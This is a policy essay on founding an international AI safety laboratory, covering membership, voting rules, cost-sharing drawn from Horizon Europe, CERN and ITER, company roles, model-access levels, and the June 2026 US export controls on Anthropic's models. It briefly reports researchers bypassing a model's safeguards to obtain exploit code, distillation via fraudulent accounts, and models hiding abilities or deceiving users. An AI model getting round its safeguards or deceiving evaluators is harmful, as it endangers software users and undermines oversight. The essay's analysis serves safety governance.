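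Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to resist admitting the Chinese government, so they suggested admitting individual Chinese scientists, university centres and technical organisations as associates or observers. This would keep researchers in contact while their governments disagreed. But the Chinese government would have made no commitments, would have no particular reason to accept the results, and could stop its scientists from attending at any time.

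By contrast, Petropoulos and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, propose a European-led laboratory that would include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as founders. These three countries pay into Horizon Europe but have no vote in it, so founding status would be a considerable improvement for them. The plan combines weighted votes, which give some members more say than others, with supermajorities, which require well over half the votes for a decision, for example two-thirds.

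Founders could easily miss that a two-thirds rule, which is meant to protect minorities, can give the largest payer a veto if votes match payments. Suppose that five members pay 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the budget, and that an important decision needs two-thirds of the votes. The largest payer can block the decision alone, because the other four have only 60% between them. The second largest can block it with the help of any other member. If each member had one vote, as at CERN, the decision would need four of the five, and no member could block it alone.

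This would become a serious problem if the United States joined. Its economy is about as large as those of the EU, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada combined, so votes based on economic size would give it around half of the total. The other members could cap any one country's share of the votes at, say, 30%, which would remove the veto under a two-thirds rule. The United States might then object to paying for half of the laboratory with less than a third of the votes. The members would probably find it easier to agree on a lower US payment in exchange for the cap than on a larger payment without matching votes.

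Two other proposals differ mainly in the role they give the United States. Researchers at Stanford University have proposed a multilateral AI research institute that the United States would set up with like-minded countries. A "Blueprint" from November 2025 is meant for mid-sized powers, which have good scientists and some money but cannot match American or Chinese spending alone. American leadership would bring the Stanford institute closer to the leading developers, but its partners would depend on the US government's continued interest. A body of mid-sized powers would avoid that dependence and have a fairer balance of votes, since no member could easily dominate. However, its members would have to negotiate for access to nearly every important model or build their own at great expense.

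### A small group or a wide membership?

The main choice for founders is between a few like-minded states and a wide membership that includes the United States and China. The best choice depends on how much the founders value speed, legitimacy, secrecy and access to developers.

A small group should be faster, although the recent record is less clear. WAICO went from a proposal to 29 signatures in about a year, which is quick for an organisation of that size. Its single sponsor also offered the headquarters, and its aims were broad enough for most governments to accept. But nearly four months after the signing, only China had ratified. EFAI has seven founders and plans to start work within about six months of its launch.

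Disagreement among members probably causes more delay than the number of members does, and a body that included both the United States and China would have a lot of disagreement. The number of members still matters when every member must consent. If each member independently has a 95% chance of approving a proposal, ten members will all approve it about 60% of the time, and thirty-eight members will all approve it about 14% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments bargain and influence one another, but they are a good reason for a large body to use majority votes for ordinary business.

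Wide membership would make a body more legitimate. Adan and colleagues argue that a broader Network would be more credible and might spot safety problems that a narrower group would overlook. A laboratory also has a more practical reason to include many countries, because its findings are useful only if governments act on them. If researchers from Europe and North America reported that a Chinese model could help to make a weapon, Chinese officials might dismiss the report as an attack by rivals. American officials would probably treat a WAICO report on an American model the same way.

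A small laboratory can reduce this problem by publishing its methods so that others can repeat the tests, as the Paris signatories intend to do with their non-sensitive material. This works well for ordinary failures, such as a model ignoring instructions, but less well for dangerous abilities, because the details that would convince a sceptic are often the ones the laboratory has to keep secret. A government may believe the results of those tests only if its own experts were present.

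The need for secrecy is a reason to keep membership small, at least for some kinds of work. Adan and colleagues distinguish between information that institutes can share at little risk, such as definitions of AI incidents, evaluation standards and testing software, and information that could help a rival, such as details of a model's architecture and techniques for drawing out its full abilities during a test. They suggest that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence and have secure facilities. That group would be much smaller than the Network, and would include some EU members but not others, because their intelligence relationships differ.

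Keeping a laboratory's membership small does not by itself make it secure. If every member can see everything, one careless member can expose all of it, and a friendly country with poor cybersecurity could leak more than a rival whose researchers had access only to public material. Founders should assess each country's actual security as well as its alliances.

A laboratory would lose more access to developers if the United States were absent than if China were. Most leading models belong to American companies, and their weights are secret. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so safety researchers anywhere can download and study them without permission. A laboratory without China could still do a good deal of useful research, though it would miss the unreleased models and have no contact in Beijing if it found something alarming in a published one. Without the United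 States or firm agreements with American companies, it would often be studying models that were no longer at the frontier.

American membership would help with access but would not guarantee it. The American government can encourage its companies to cooperate, but it could also use its position inside the laboratory to decide what each partner sees. The other members would still need the United States to commit not to interrupt agreed research with export controls. It would be better to learn whether it would refuse before anyone paid for a building.

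A small voting core for sensitive research, with a much wider circle for everything else, seems most workable. The core could start with countries that already have capable institutes and good security, and the founders should invite the United States to join it, with a cap on its votes. The wider circle would develop benchmarks, testing software and incident definitions, which carry little risk and gain most from wide use. China could take part there as a government, with its own officials and scientists. This goes further than Adan and colleagues suggested for the Network, but China would have less reason to reject the results of tests it had helped to design.

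A fair objection is that countries in the wider circle would feel like second-class members, and some would stay away or join WAICO instead. Adan and colleagues warn that formal status may disappoint countries that expected more. The founders can reduce the resentment by publishing what a country must do to enter the core, but some will remain because some countries will not be admitted however well they perform. The laboratory should at least offer those countries benefits such as training, computing time and a real part in choosing what to test.

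Governments could also pursue a wide political agreement separately from a small laboratory. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the United Kingdom's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Governments could use the G20 to agree on which dangers matter most while a smaller group works out how to test for them. Delaying the laboratory until the diplomacy succeeds would be a mistake because the models are changing so fast.

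### Companies as members, advisers or suppliers

Companies have the models, the computers and many of the best researchers, so a safety laboratory has to work with them. They could be voting members, non-voting advisers or contracted suppliers.

The Paris Declaration, which company heads signed alongside national leaders, is a modest precedent for treating companies as partners of governments. The nine signatories also show why choosing company members is difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI build frontier models, while Synthesia is best known for AI video and Hugging Face for hosting other people's models. Google, which has some of the most capable models, did not sign. If a laboratory gave a vote to every willing company, it would include some with little to offer and might still lack some it needed most.

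Giving companies voting membership would also create conflicts of interest. A company could vote on whether the laboratory tests its own product, or a competitor's, and in what order. It might learn a rival's secrets from the results. Even if company representatives behaved properly, outsiders would doubt a favourable report on a model whose maker sat on the governing board. Adan and colleagues point out that people already criticise AI safety institutes for being too close to companies.

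Funders can influence a body much as voting members do. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory with EUR 800 million in private pledges over five years, a large part of its initial funding. This may be reasonable for a laboratory that builds models, since the investors also want good models. A safety laboratory should not depend so heavily on private money, because its funders would include the companies whose products it was testing.

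Adan and colleagues propose making companies observers, limited to particular working groups. This seems right for technical advice, because company engineers know how their models behave and can tell researchers when a test is badly designed. But an adviser has no duty to supply anything, so a company could attend every meeting and comment helpfully on others' work without ever giving the laboratory access to its newest model.

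A supply contract is a better way to secure access because it can specify which models the company will provide, how soon after training, for how long, and what researchers may do with them. The company should have a short period to check draft reports for trade secrets and dangerous details, but it should not be able to block publication just because the findings are embarrassing. The laboratory should also sign with several companies so it still has work to do if one withdraws.

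Getting companies to sign is the harder problem. Adan and colleagues note that companies may be less willing to make voluntary agreements with one institute if they know it will share the results with others. Each additional member of the laboratory adds to this reluctance, since a company that trusts the British institute may not trust twenty governments. The contract could limit detailed results to the voting core and give other members a summary.

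Companies would also benefit from a shared laboratory. As more governments demand tests before release, a developer may have to repeat similar evaluations in many countries, each with its own methods and staff. Common procedures would make this easier. If twenty governments agreed to accept one set of results, a developer would have a good commercial reason to supply its model, even if more people then saw how it performed.

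## How should members share the cost?

Most shared research programmes charge each country according to the size of its economy. This is a reasonable guide to what the country can afford, but not to how much its researchers will get back. Horizon Europe corrects payments afterwards to account for the difference, which works fairly well for a grant programme. In an AI safety laboratory, the same correction would be hard to calculate and probably harmful.

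### The GDP key and its winners and losers

Horizon 2020 used a GDP key to set what associated countries contributed. The EU divided a country's GDP by EU members' combined GDP, then multiplied the programme's budget by the result. A country with an economy a tenth the size of the EU's therefore added 10 cents to every euro the EU budgeted. If it was the only outside contributor, it supplied 10 of every 110 cents, so its researchers had to win about 9% of the grant money for the country to break even.

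A country's payment was not adjusted afterwards for the grants its researchers won, so a country with strong universities could receive much more than it paid in, while one whose researchers rarely won still paid the full amount. Renda and colleagues note that governments often found such a loss hard to justify at home.

In the 2007–2013 programme that preceded Horizon 2020 and used the same kind of key, Israel paid in EUR 535 million and its researchers won EUR 875 million, or about EUR 1.64 for every euro paid. Swiss researchers won some 10% more than Switzerland paid. Norway has at times been a net payer, even though its researchers are among the strongest performers in EU programmes. Oil and gas probably explain part of this, since they raise Norway's GDP, and so its contribution, without adding many scientists.

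### What countries pay under Horizon Europe

Associated countries now pay an operational contribution and a participation fee each year. The GDP key normally still determines the operational contribution, and the fee is normally 4% of that contribution. A country with an operational contribution of EUR 100 million therefore pays EUR 104 million, and the correction mechanism does not apply to the EUR 4 million fee.

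Countries with big economies pay large sums. The United Kingdom's GDP was 18.3% of the EU's in 2023, and Agence Europe's *A political agreement has been reached on UK's participation in Horizon Europe* put the UK's expected payment at about EUR 2.43 billion a year.

The main change from Horizon 2020 is that the European Union's regulation requires a regular automatic correction of any "significant imbalance" between what an associated country pays and what its organisations receive. The regulation does not define "significant", so each agreement sets its own threshold. Switzerland's 2025 agreement with the EU includes a correction mechanism, and the Commission's proposal for FP10 keeps the requirement, according to EU Monitor's *Bijlagen bij COM(2025)543* (2025).

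### A worked example

The agreements compare a country's contribution with the competitive grants it wins, leaving out the share of the programme's money that goes on administration, prizes and other items. Suppose a country's operational contribution is EUR 100 million. If competitive grants made up 90% of spending, the country would break even by winning EUR 90 million.

The European Commission's *International Agreement between the European Union and the Republic of Turkey* (2022) uses the usual threshold of 8%. It corrects imbalances in either direction, but only the part above the threshold. Suppose Türkiye contributes EUR 100 million. If its researchers win EUR 115 million, Türkiye keeps the first EUR 8 million of the surplus and owes the other EUR 7 million. If they win EUR 90 million, Türkiye bears the first EUR 8 million of the shortfall and gets EUR 2 million back. The EU makes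 the calculation two years after the year in question.

The United Kingdom has harsher terms. Under its trade agreement with the EU, which the Council of the EU published, it owes nothing extra after a single very good year. But if its researchers win over 8% more than it paid in each of two consecutive years, it owes the whole surplus for both. For example, if it paid EUR 100 million each year and its researchers won EUR 115 million each year, it would owe another EUR 15 million for each year.

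The trade agreement gave the United Kingdom no automatic refund if its researchers won less than it paid in. The two sides added one in December 2023 because British organisations had missed the start of the programme. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Decision No 1/2023 of the Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes* (2024), the refund covers only the part of a shortfall above 16% of the contribution. If the United Kingdom pays in EUR 100 million and its researchers win EUR 90 million, it gets nothing back. If they win EUR 80 million, it gets EUR 4 million.

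The *Agreement on the participation of Canada in Union programmes* (EUR-Lex, 2024) sets no threshold and provides for the full difference to be corrected, in either direction, three years later.

| Researchers win | Türkiye | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 115 million | Pays 7 million more | Pays 15 million more, if the surplus also exceeds 8% in an adjacent year | Pays 15 million more |
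| EUR 90 million | Gets 2 million back | Gets nothing back | Gets 10 million back |
| EUR 80 million | Gets 12 million back | Gets 4 million back | Gets 20 million back |

Under the British rule, winning slightly more can wipe out the country's surplus at the threshold. If researchers win EUR 108 million every year, the country keeps a surplus of 8 million, but if they win EUR 109 million every year, it owes all 9 million. A finance ministry that looked only at the balance would therefore prefer that they win slightly less. Türkiye's rule avoids this, because winning more never reduces the country's surplus.

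On a contribution of EUR 100 million, a country on Türkiye's terms can gain at most EUR 4 million in a year and lose at most EUR 12 million, including the 4% fee. On the same contribution, the United Kingdom can lose up to EUR 20 million. Its actual contribution is about EUR 2.43 billion, so it bears roughly the first EUR 390 million of any annual shortfall, compared with about EUR 195 million under the usual rule.

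That difference may matter soon. Renda and colleagues report that British organisations had received EUR 1.3 billion from Horizon Europe by the end of 2025, two years after association. This suggests that British researchers had still received much less than Britain had paid in, although the figure is not directly comparable with two years of payments because the EU awards grants from each year's budget over a longer period.

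The United Kingdom also receives its refund as a reduction in a later payment. A refund due after 2027 reduces its contribution to the next programme, if it takes part. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's text does not provide for a cash refund if the United Kingdom stays out. Canada is better protected because it can claim the money even if it does not join.

Renda and colleagues think the correction mechanism has made association less risky and easier to defend politically. This seems right, but the mechanism has also removed most of the profit. Under the rule that applies to Türkiye, Israel would have had to return almost EUR 300 million of its EUR 340 million surplus from the 2007–2013 programme. A strong research country now has to justify association mainly by what its scientists learn and whom they work with.

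### Paying for what you win

Canada's agreement goes furthest in this direction. Its operational contribution is a fixed sum that rises from EUR 16.1 million in 2024 to EUR 32.1 million in 2027, while its participation fee rises from 2% to 4%. Under the GDP key, Canada would have paid about EUR 800 million a year, because its economy is 11.6% of the size of the EU's and Pillar II spends roughly EUR 7 billion a year.

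The fixed payment can be small because the full correction comes later. If Canadian researchers win EUR 60 million from the 2027 budget, Canada will eventually pay for nearly all of it. In effect, Canada funds its own researchers, lets the EU's evaluators choose the projects, and pays a fee of about EUR 1 million a year, which is cheap for access to European research networks.

An AI body could offer a similar arrangement to late joiners that want to work on a few projects, charging them the cost of their own part plus a modest fee. It could not finance the whole laboratory this way, because somebody has to pay for the building, the security staff and the first computers before there are any projects to join.

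### Paying less when excluded

Another rule in the British agreement would be useful to an AI body. If the EU excludes British organisations from some grant competitions, the United Kingdom's contribution later falls in proportion. If those competitions account for 10% of the year's commitments, the United Kingdom pays 10% less. It can also complain that the conditions of a competition shut its researchers out in practice, but the joint committee will consider the complaint only if the British application rate was at least 25% below its usual level.

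In an AI laboratory, a member whose staff could not work on a classified project would stop paying for some or all of it. This would address one of the worst features of partial membership, which is that a country can lose the research it joined for and still owe the full fee. The other members would have to cover the missing money, so they would also think harder before excluding anyone.

A full refund may be too generous, though. If the classified project produces a way to stop a model from hiding its abilities, the excluded country benefits too. The founders could refund half the cost, or refund everything when the results stay secret and nothing when the laboratory publishes them.

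Under the British agreement, the United Kingdom can object to its contribution if the programme's budget grows more than 5% above its initial size, and can leave if the budget grows more than 15% above it. Both rights depend on further conditions, such as a rise in the EU's spending ceiling.

The founders of an AI safety body should expect this problem, because the cost of computers for studying frontier models could easily rise by far more than 15%. If members had a right to leave at that point, they could go just when the laboratory needed more money. A safer arrangement would fix a core budget for staff and security over several years and pay for large compute purchases through optional programmes like CERN's, which a member could decline without leaving the laboratory.

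### CERN and ITER

CERN and ITER build shared machines, so their members split the cost rather than compete for grants. CERN's members pay in proportion to national income, and its Convention lets the Council cap any one member's share. A cap keeps the largest member from paying for almost everything and the others from depending on one government.

At ITER, the EU hosts the reactor and pays much more than any other member. The other six pay equal shares of the construction cost, although the American economy is many times larger than the Russian or South Korean one. A large host share is reasonable because construction brings contracts and jobs to the surrounding region. Equal shares for the others are simple and give no partner an obvious claim to greater importance, but they only suit members that can all afford the same amount.

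ITER's members pay largely with in-kind contributions, meaning components that their own companies make. Governments like this because the money is spent at home and their engineers learn to build difficult equipment. A member that promised a component also has to cover any increase in its price. But parts from many countries have to fit together, and a delay in one can hold up everyone.

In-kind payment would be attractive to an AI laboratory too. One member could lend engineers, another supply machine time, and a third provide a secure building. But these contributions are hard to value. AI chips lose value quickly, so a government that promised EUR 50 million of chips and delivered them two years late would have provided much less than it promised. The founders should value equipment at its market price on the day it arrives, and require enough cash to pay for salaries and electricity.

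### Three rules for five members

Suppose five countries set up an AI laboratory, and their shares of the group's total GDP are 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The table shows what percentage of the budget each would pay under three rules. The third is a simplified version of ITER's arrangement, with country A as host.

| Country | GDP key | GDP key with a 25% cap | Host pays 45%, the rest pay equally |
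|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 | 45 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 13.75 |
| C | 20 | 25 | 13.75 |
| D | 10 | 16.7 | 13.75 |
| E | 5 | 8.3 | 13.75 |

The cap helps A at the expense of the smaller countries. When A's share falls from 40% to 25%, the others have to cover the remaining 15%. Dividing this by GDP pushes B above 25%, so B is capped too, and redistributing B's excess pushes C over the cap as well. D and E are left to cover the last 25% of the budget, and each pays two-thirds more than under the plain GDP key.

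E does even worse under the host rule. Its share rises 2.75-fold, from 5% to 13.75%. B, whose economy is five times as large, pays the same amount and saves almost half of its original share. E would probably refuse these terms unless it got something valuable in return, and a laboratory that wanted small countries with good researchers would lose them.

Founders could keep the 25% cap without raising anyone else's payment, but the laboratory would then collect only 85% of its planned budget. A 30% cap is a better compromise for a group this small. A would pay 30%, B about 29%, C 23%, D just under 12% and E just under 6%. The effect of a cap depends heavily on the number of members. With four members, a 25% cap would force them all to pay equally, regardless of the size of their economies.

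### Why a laboratory should not correct for returns

A correction mechanism needs a reliable measure of what each country received. Horizon Europe has one because every grant goes to organisations with known addresses, and the Commission records the amounts in a database. Officials can add up the grants to British universities and companies and compare the total with Britain's payment.

A laboratory has no equivalent figure. Suppose it spends EUR 200 million a year on salaries, 200 million on chips and 100 million on buildings and power. The host country would appear to do extremely well, since the staff live there and the laboratory buys its electricity there. If the chips came from an American company and the United States was not a member, 40% of the EUR 500 million budget would go outside the membership. Most members would then show a shortfall, and the host's surplus might not cover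 their refunds.

Horizon Europe avoids this problem because the EU can absorb a refund to Türkiye in its own budget, and it collects the extra payment when Turkish researchers do well. The correction applies only to associated countries, so the Netherlands pays nothing extra when Dutch universities win more than their share. A laboratory owned jointly by several governments would have no such central payer.

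Even with perfect spending records, a correction based on contracts and salaries would leave out the most important benefit countries receive, which is the research itself. If the laboratory invents a test that reveals when a model is deceiving its users, every country can benefit, including those that paid nothing. A member that received no contracts might gain more than the host, for example because its hospitals use the model that failed the test.

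### Fair return and what parliaments want

Fair return is the principle that a country should get back roughly what it pays in, through grants, contracts or posts. Horizon Europe applies a version of it in some of its partnerships, where participating states add their own money to the EU's. Unless they all agree otherwise, each state's contribution to projects depends on the funding that applicants from that state request. This reassures finance ministries that their money will support their own country's researchers. But if a state has little money left, a strong project could go unfunded because one of its partners is based there.

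The same principle would do more harm in a safety laboratory. If a director had to give 5% of the posts to a country that paid 5% of the budget, a vacancy would eventually go to the second-best candidate. Contracts would go to weaker suppliers for the same reason. Splitting the computers among several countries to give each a visible share would be particularly unwise, because every additional site needs guards, staff and network connections, and is another place where a thief could try to copy a model's weights.

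Parliaments approve the money, and they want to see what their country gains from it. Norway accepted that it paid in more than it won back because its evaluations found gains in research quality, competitiveness and innovation. Even so, the evaluation of its participation in the last two programmes recommended a target for financial returns, and later Norwegian strategies included one. If a rich and satisfied participant wants a target, less enthusiastic governments will probably want one too.

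Founders should take that seriously, because a laboratory that loses political support will lose its budget, however good its science is. But they can offer visible benefits without reserving contracts. Each member could send a set number of visiting researchers who met the laboratory's standards, and could ask for tests of models that its public services use. The laboratory could also report annually what each country had contributed and received, including training and advice for its national AI safety institute.

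The Council of the EU's text has a useful procedure for countries that still feel they are getting too little. When the British shortfall exceeds 12%, the United Kingdom can request a performance review. The joint committee then has three months to examine the data and propose measures, which apply for a year. If the shortfall is above 16% after that, the United Kingdom can leave or ask for further changes, including to its future payments.

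An AI laboratory could use this kind of review instead of an automatic refund. If a country had sent no visiting researchers for three years, reviewers might find that security clearance took too long or that its universities did not know about the scheme. Fixing either problem would help the country more than a small refund.

### How much money?

In the best-known estimate, Petropoulos and colleagues put the cost of a laboratory that would build its own advanced models at EUR 30–35 billion over three years. That is EUR 10–12 billion a year, which is close to Horizon Europe's entire annual budget and more than four times what the United Kingdom pays towards it.

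A body that only studied models would need far less money than the larger project, although it would still need compute to test them. There is no settled estimate of its budget, so the figures here use EUR 500 million a year as an illustration. Country E would pay EUR 25 million a year under the plain GDP key, or about EUR 69 million if every member except the host paid an equal share. In the larger project, it would pay EUR 500–580 million under the GDP key or EUR 1.4–1.6 billion with equal shares.

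Most governments could accept a bad formula at the smaller scale, but at the larger scale it could decide whether a country joins. This is a good argument for starting with a safety-only laboratory, because the founders could agree on a simple GDP key with a cap and begin work while they argued about anything more expensive. The argument is weaker if companies refuse to lend their models, since the laboratory would then have to build its own or study older ones.

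### Company money

Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the EU, member countries and private partners fund the core of the laboratory's budget. Industry would also fund particular programmes, and the laboratory would earn money by licensing its technology and renting out computing capacity. Member countries would keep ultimate control.

A safety laboratory could not count on most of this income. Its tests are most useful when every developer and government can use them for free, so it should not try to earn much from licences. It could rent out spare machines, but giving outside customers access to a secure computer that holds unreleased models would be a security risk.

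Another reasonable way for companies to contribute is through a levy. Member governments could charge developers based on their revenue or the compute they use for training, and pass the money to the laboratory. The companies creating the risk would help pay for studying it, and no single company could threaten to withdraw its donation after an unwelcome report. But governments could only tax companies within their reach, so if the United States stayed out, the levy would miss much of the industry or fall only on its sales in member countries.

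Access to a company's models should not count towards its home country's payment. Nobody could put a fair price on this access, and a government could claim to have paid its full share while the company limited what researchers saw. Contracts should cover access separately, and governments should pay in money or equipment.

### Should votes follow payments?

Large contributors usually want more votes, with some reason, since a country that pays 40% of the budget will not want four smaller countries to spend its money as they like. But matching votes to payments can give the largest payer a veto and leave the smallest member with too few votes to affect any decision.

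If votes match payments under the 25% cap and an important decision needs at least two-thirds of the votes, Country E's 8.3% can never change the result. Any three of the other four countries have at least two-thirds without E, and any two fall short even with E's votes. E would therefore pay two-thirds more than under the plain GDP key and have no influence on these decisions. With a 30% cap, E would have fewer votes but could sometimes decide the outcome, for example when B, C and D were in favour and A was against.

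One vote per country, as at CERN, would protect E but not A. A double majority is probably the best rule for the budget. A proposal would need support from at least three of the five countries, together paying at least half of the costs. With a 30% cap, the three smallest countries could not pass a budget alone, because they pay only about 41%. A could not block one alone, because the other four pay 70%.

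How much a member pays should not affect its vote on scientific matters, such as which models to test or whether to publish a result. The largest contributor may well be home to a company whose model has just failed a test, and that member should not be able to use its money to delay the report.

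## Who should get access to advanced models and sensitive research?

The EU can exclude countries from a sensitive grant competition even if they help pay for it. An AI safety laboratory would need a similar power to exclude countries from its own projects. But it would have much less control over access to the models it studied, because the company that owned a model, or that company's government, could withdraw access.

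### How the EU closes sensitive calls

Article 22(5) of the European Union's Horizon Europe Regulation covers research that affects the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. The EU can limit a call for such research to organisations in its member states, or to those in member states and in associated or other countries that it names. Any limit on a member of the European Economic Area, such as Norway, must respect the EEA Agreement. The article gives the United Kingdom and Canada no equivalent protection.

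The EU can also look at who controls an organisation. In exceptional cases, it can exclude an EU-based company, or set conditions for its participation, if the company's owner is a non-associated country or a firm from one. A Dutch chip designer with an American parent could therefore be excluded, even though its location would normally make it eligible.

Article 20 adds rules for classified information. Before work begins, participants must prove that national security authorities have cleared their staff or premises. If the research takes place outside the EU, the EU must also have a security agreement with the country concerned. In space research, HaDEA's *Measures concerning security sensitive or classified content* distinguishes topics that restrict who may take part from topics where the participating countries may restrict who sees certain results. An AI body should also decide separately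 who may join a project and who may see its results, because a country that cannot safely join may still be able to use the findings safely.

The EU's plans for these powers caused a dispute as soon as Horizon Europe began. In March 2021, Times Higher Education's *Non-EU scientists face exclusion* reported that British, Israeli and Swiss scientists were likely to be shut out of some quantum computing and space projects. Science Business' *Brussels stands firm on plan to limit foreign access* described a document in which the Commission promised to keep the vast majority of the programme open. For sensitive projects, however, the Commission treated organisations in associated countries as ineligible from the start. It said it might admit close partners if they met specific criteria, which put the burden of proof on the partners.

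Such exclusions are rare. The European Commission's *Research Security* page says they apply in a limited number of cases, and the Israel Innovation Authority's *Restrictions on Participation*, a guide for applicants from an affected country, calls them "quite exceptional". But counting closed calls understates the harm to some researchers. For example, a quantum physicist gains little from an otherwise open programme if its few quantum computing calls are closed.

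The EU has been stricter with China. According to The Next Web's *The EU's strategic rebalancing of research partnerships with China* (2026), organisations based there are no longer automatically eligible for EU funding in AI, semiconductors, quantum technologies and biotechnology. This may matter less than it sounds, since China was already not among the countries whose participants the EU funds automatically. Restricting funding also does little to protect sensitive research, because a university that pays its own costs can still learn everything its partners learn. A ban on participation protects it better, and the EU already has one for Innovation Actions, which develop and test new products and services. Under the General Annexes to the Horizon Europe work programme, organisations based in China cannot join these projects even at their own expense.

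FP10 may bring more restrictions. Renda and colleagues, who interviewed officials and research organisations in associated countries, are concerned that the EU will apply its rules on research security and on work with both civilian and military uses in unpredictable, excessive or discriminatory ways. They also warn that the programme's close link to the proposed European Competitiveness Fund, a much larger fund for European industry, could make budgets uncertain, obscure who takes decisions, and restrict access for trusted partners.

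They recommend transparent rules that are proportionate to each project's risk, and they want the EU to build its flagship projects in AI, quantum technology and semiconductors together with associated countries. Their case is strong where a partner has expertise that the EU lacks, but weaker where the EU wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers, since suppliers in associated countries are also foreign.

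### Weights, structured access and results

Horizon Europe's rules mostly govern who may join a project. An AI laboratory would also have to decide how closely each participant can examine a model. Each increase in access makes more research possible but also increases what could be leaked.

| Access | What researchers can do | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Study the model's internal workings, retrain it, remove its safeguards, and run it without the company watching | The whole model, permanently |
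| Structured access | Test its abilities and attack its safeguards, under conditions the company sets | Dangerous answers, ways around the safeguards, and enough output to train an imitation |
| Results only | Compare findings, warn the public and plan defences | Test methods and weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet |

Just Security, a legal and policy journal, points out that a foreign adversary may not need a model's weights to benefit from its abilities. A user could get controlled information, such as code for a missile guidance system, by asking a public model the right questions.

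A user can also copy many of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model to imitate its answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but in February 2026 companies disclosed campaigns that had used fraudulent accounts to extract answers from frontier models, as another article in Just Security describes. A laboratory with structured access should therefore log queries and limit their number. This need not interfere much with research, because a good imitation usually requires far more answers than a safety test does.

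Structured access also varies in quality. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), smaller AI systems called classifiers block requests that look dangerous, along with many that are probably harmless, and the company sends the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A laboratory that tested only Fable 5 would learn how well the safeguards worked, but could badly underestimate what an attacker could do after getting past them. If its researchers ignored the notices about blocked requests, they might record Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

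There is no agreed minimum level of model access for outside evaluators. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" for these evaluators but does not define it. The Paris Declaration's promise of support for evaluation is similarly vague. RUSI also expects evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated. A laboratory's contract should therefore specify access to a version without safeguards, the number of queries allowed, and whether researchers may retrain the model or examine its internal activity.

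A laboratory given only results would have to rely on somebody else's tests. This would be cheap and fairly safe, but the laboratory could not settle a dispute between a company and a government over how dangerous a model is. Such a dispute arose in June 2026.

### The June 2026 export controls

An American executive order of 2 June set up a review of advanced models before release. The review could last up to 30 days, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly created no mandatory licensing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who would use it to find and fix software flaws.

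Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company by notifying it directly. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

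The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other researchers could check it. An international laboratory with access to the models could have repeated the tests and published independent results within days. However, this order would have cut off its foreign staff's access just when governments most needed their findings.

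On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was also available again, but only to approved partners, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to foreign partners.

The ban on foreign nationals made no exception for American allies. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United Kingdom asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The ban also covered citizens of countries in Pax Silica, which The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* describes as an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Its members include Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. A State Department representative saw no conflict between protecting critical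 technology and the group's aims, but a government that joined in the hope of secure access might disagree.

Businesses had little time to prepare. Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued on 23 June because its software developers in Canada had lost access, according to SC Magazine UK. A lawyer quoted there contrasted the order with semiconductor controls, which generally set out restrictions in advance so that companies can plan.

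The ban continued to affect public bodies after it ended. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

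The British AI Security Institute, which probably has more experience testing frontier models than any other government body outside the United States, had similar trouble. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that the institute had received no access before the model's release on 1 September, although comparable American organisations had. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

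In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a report that the White House had ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British officials. The halt had at first looked like the companies' own choice. The White House had since reversed the order after lobbying by the British AI minister, restoring access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Who blocks access matters to a laboratory because it can enforce its contract with a company that refuses to supply a model, but that contract cannot overrule the company's government.

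The rules are still unclear. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that the administration reportedly finalised its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, lists unknowns including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The founders of a laboratory would find it hard to plan around unpublished rules.

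### Protecting a laboratory from outside governments

The June order shows that a government can control a laboratory's access without being a member. Moving the laboratory to the United States would not have solved the problem, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the country. Placing French or Japanese researchers inside Anthropic would not have worked either, because its foreign employees also lost access.

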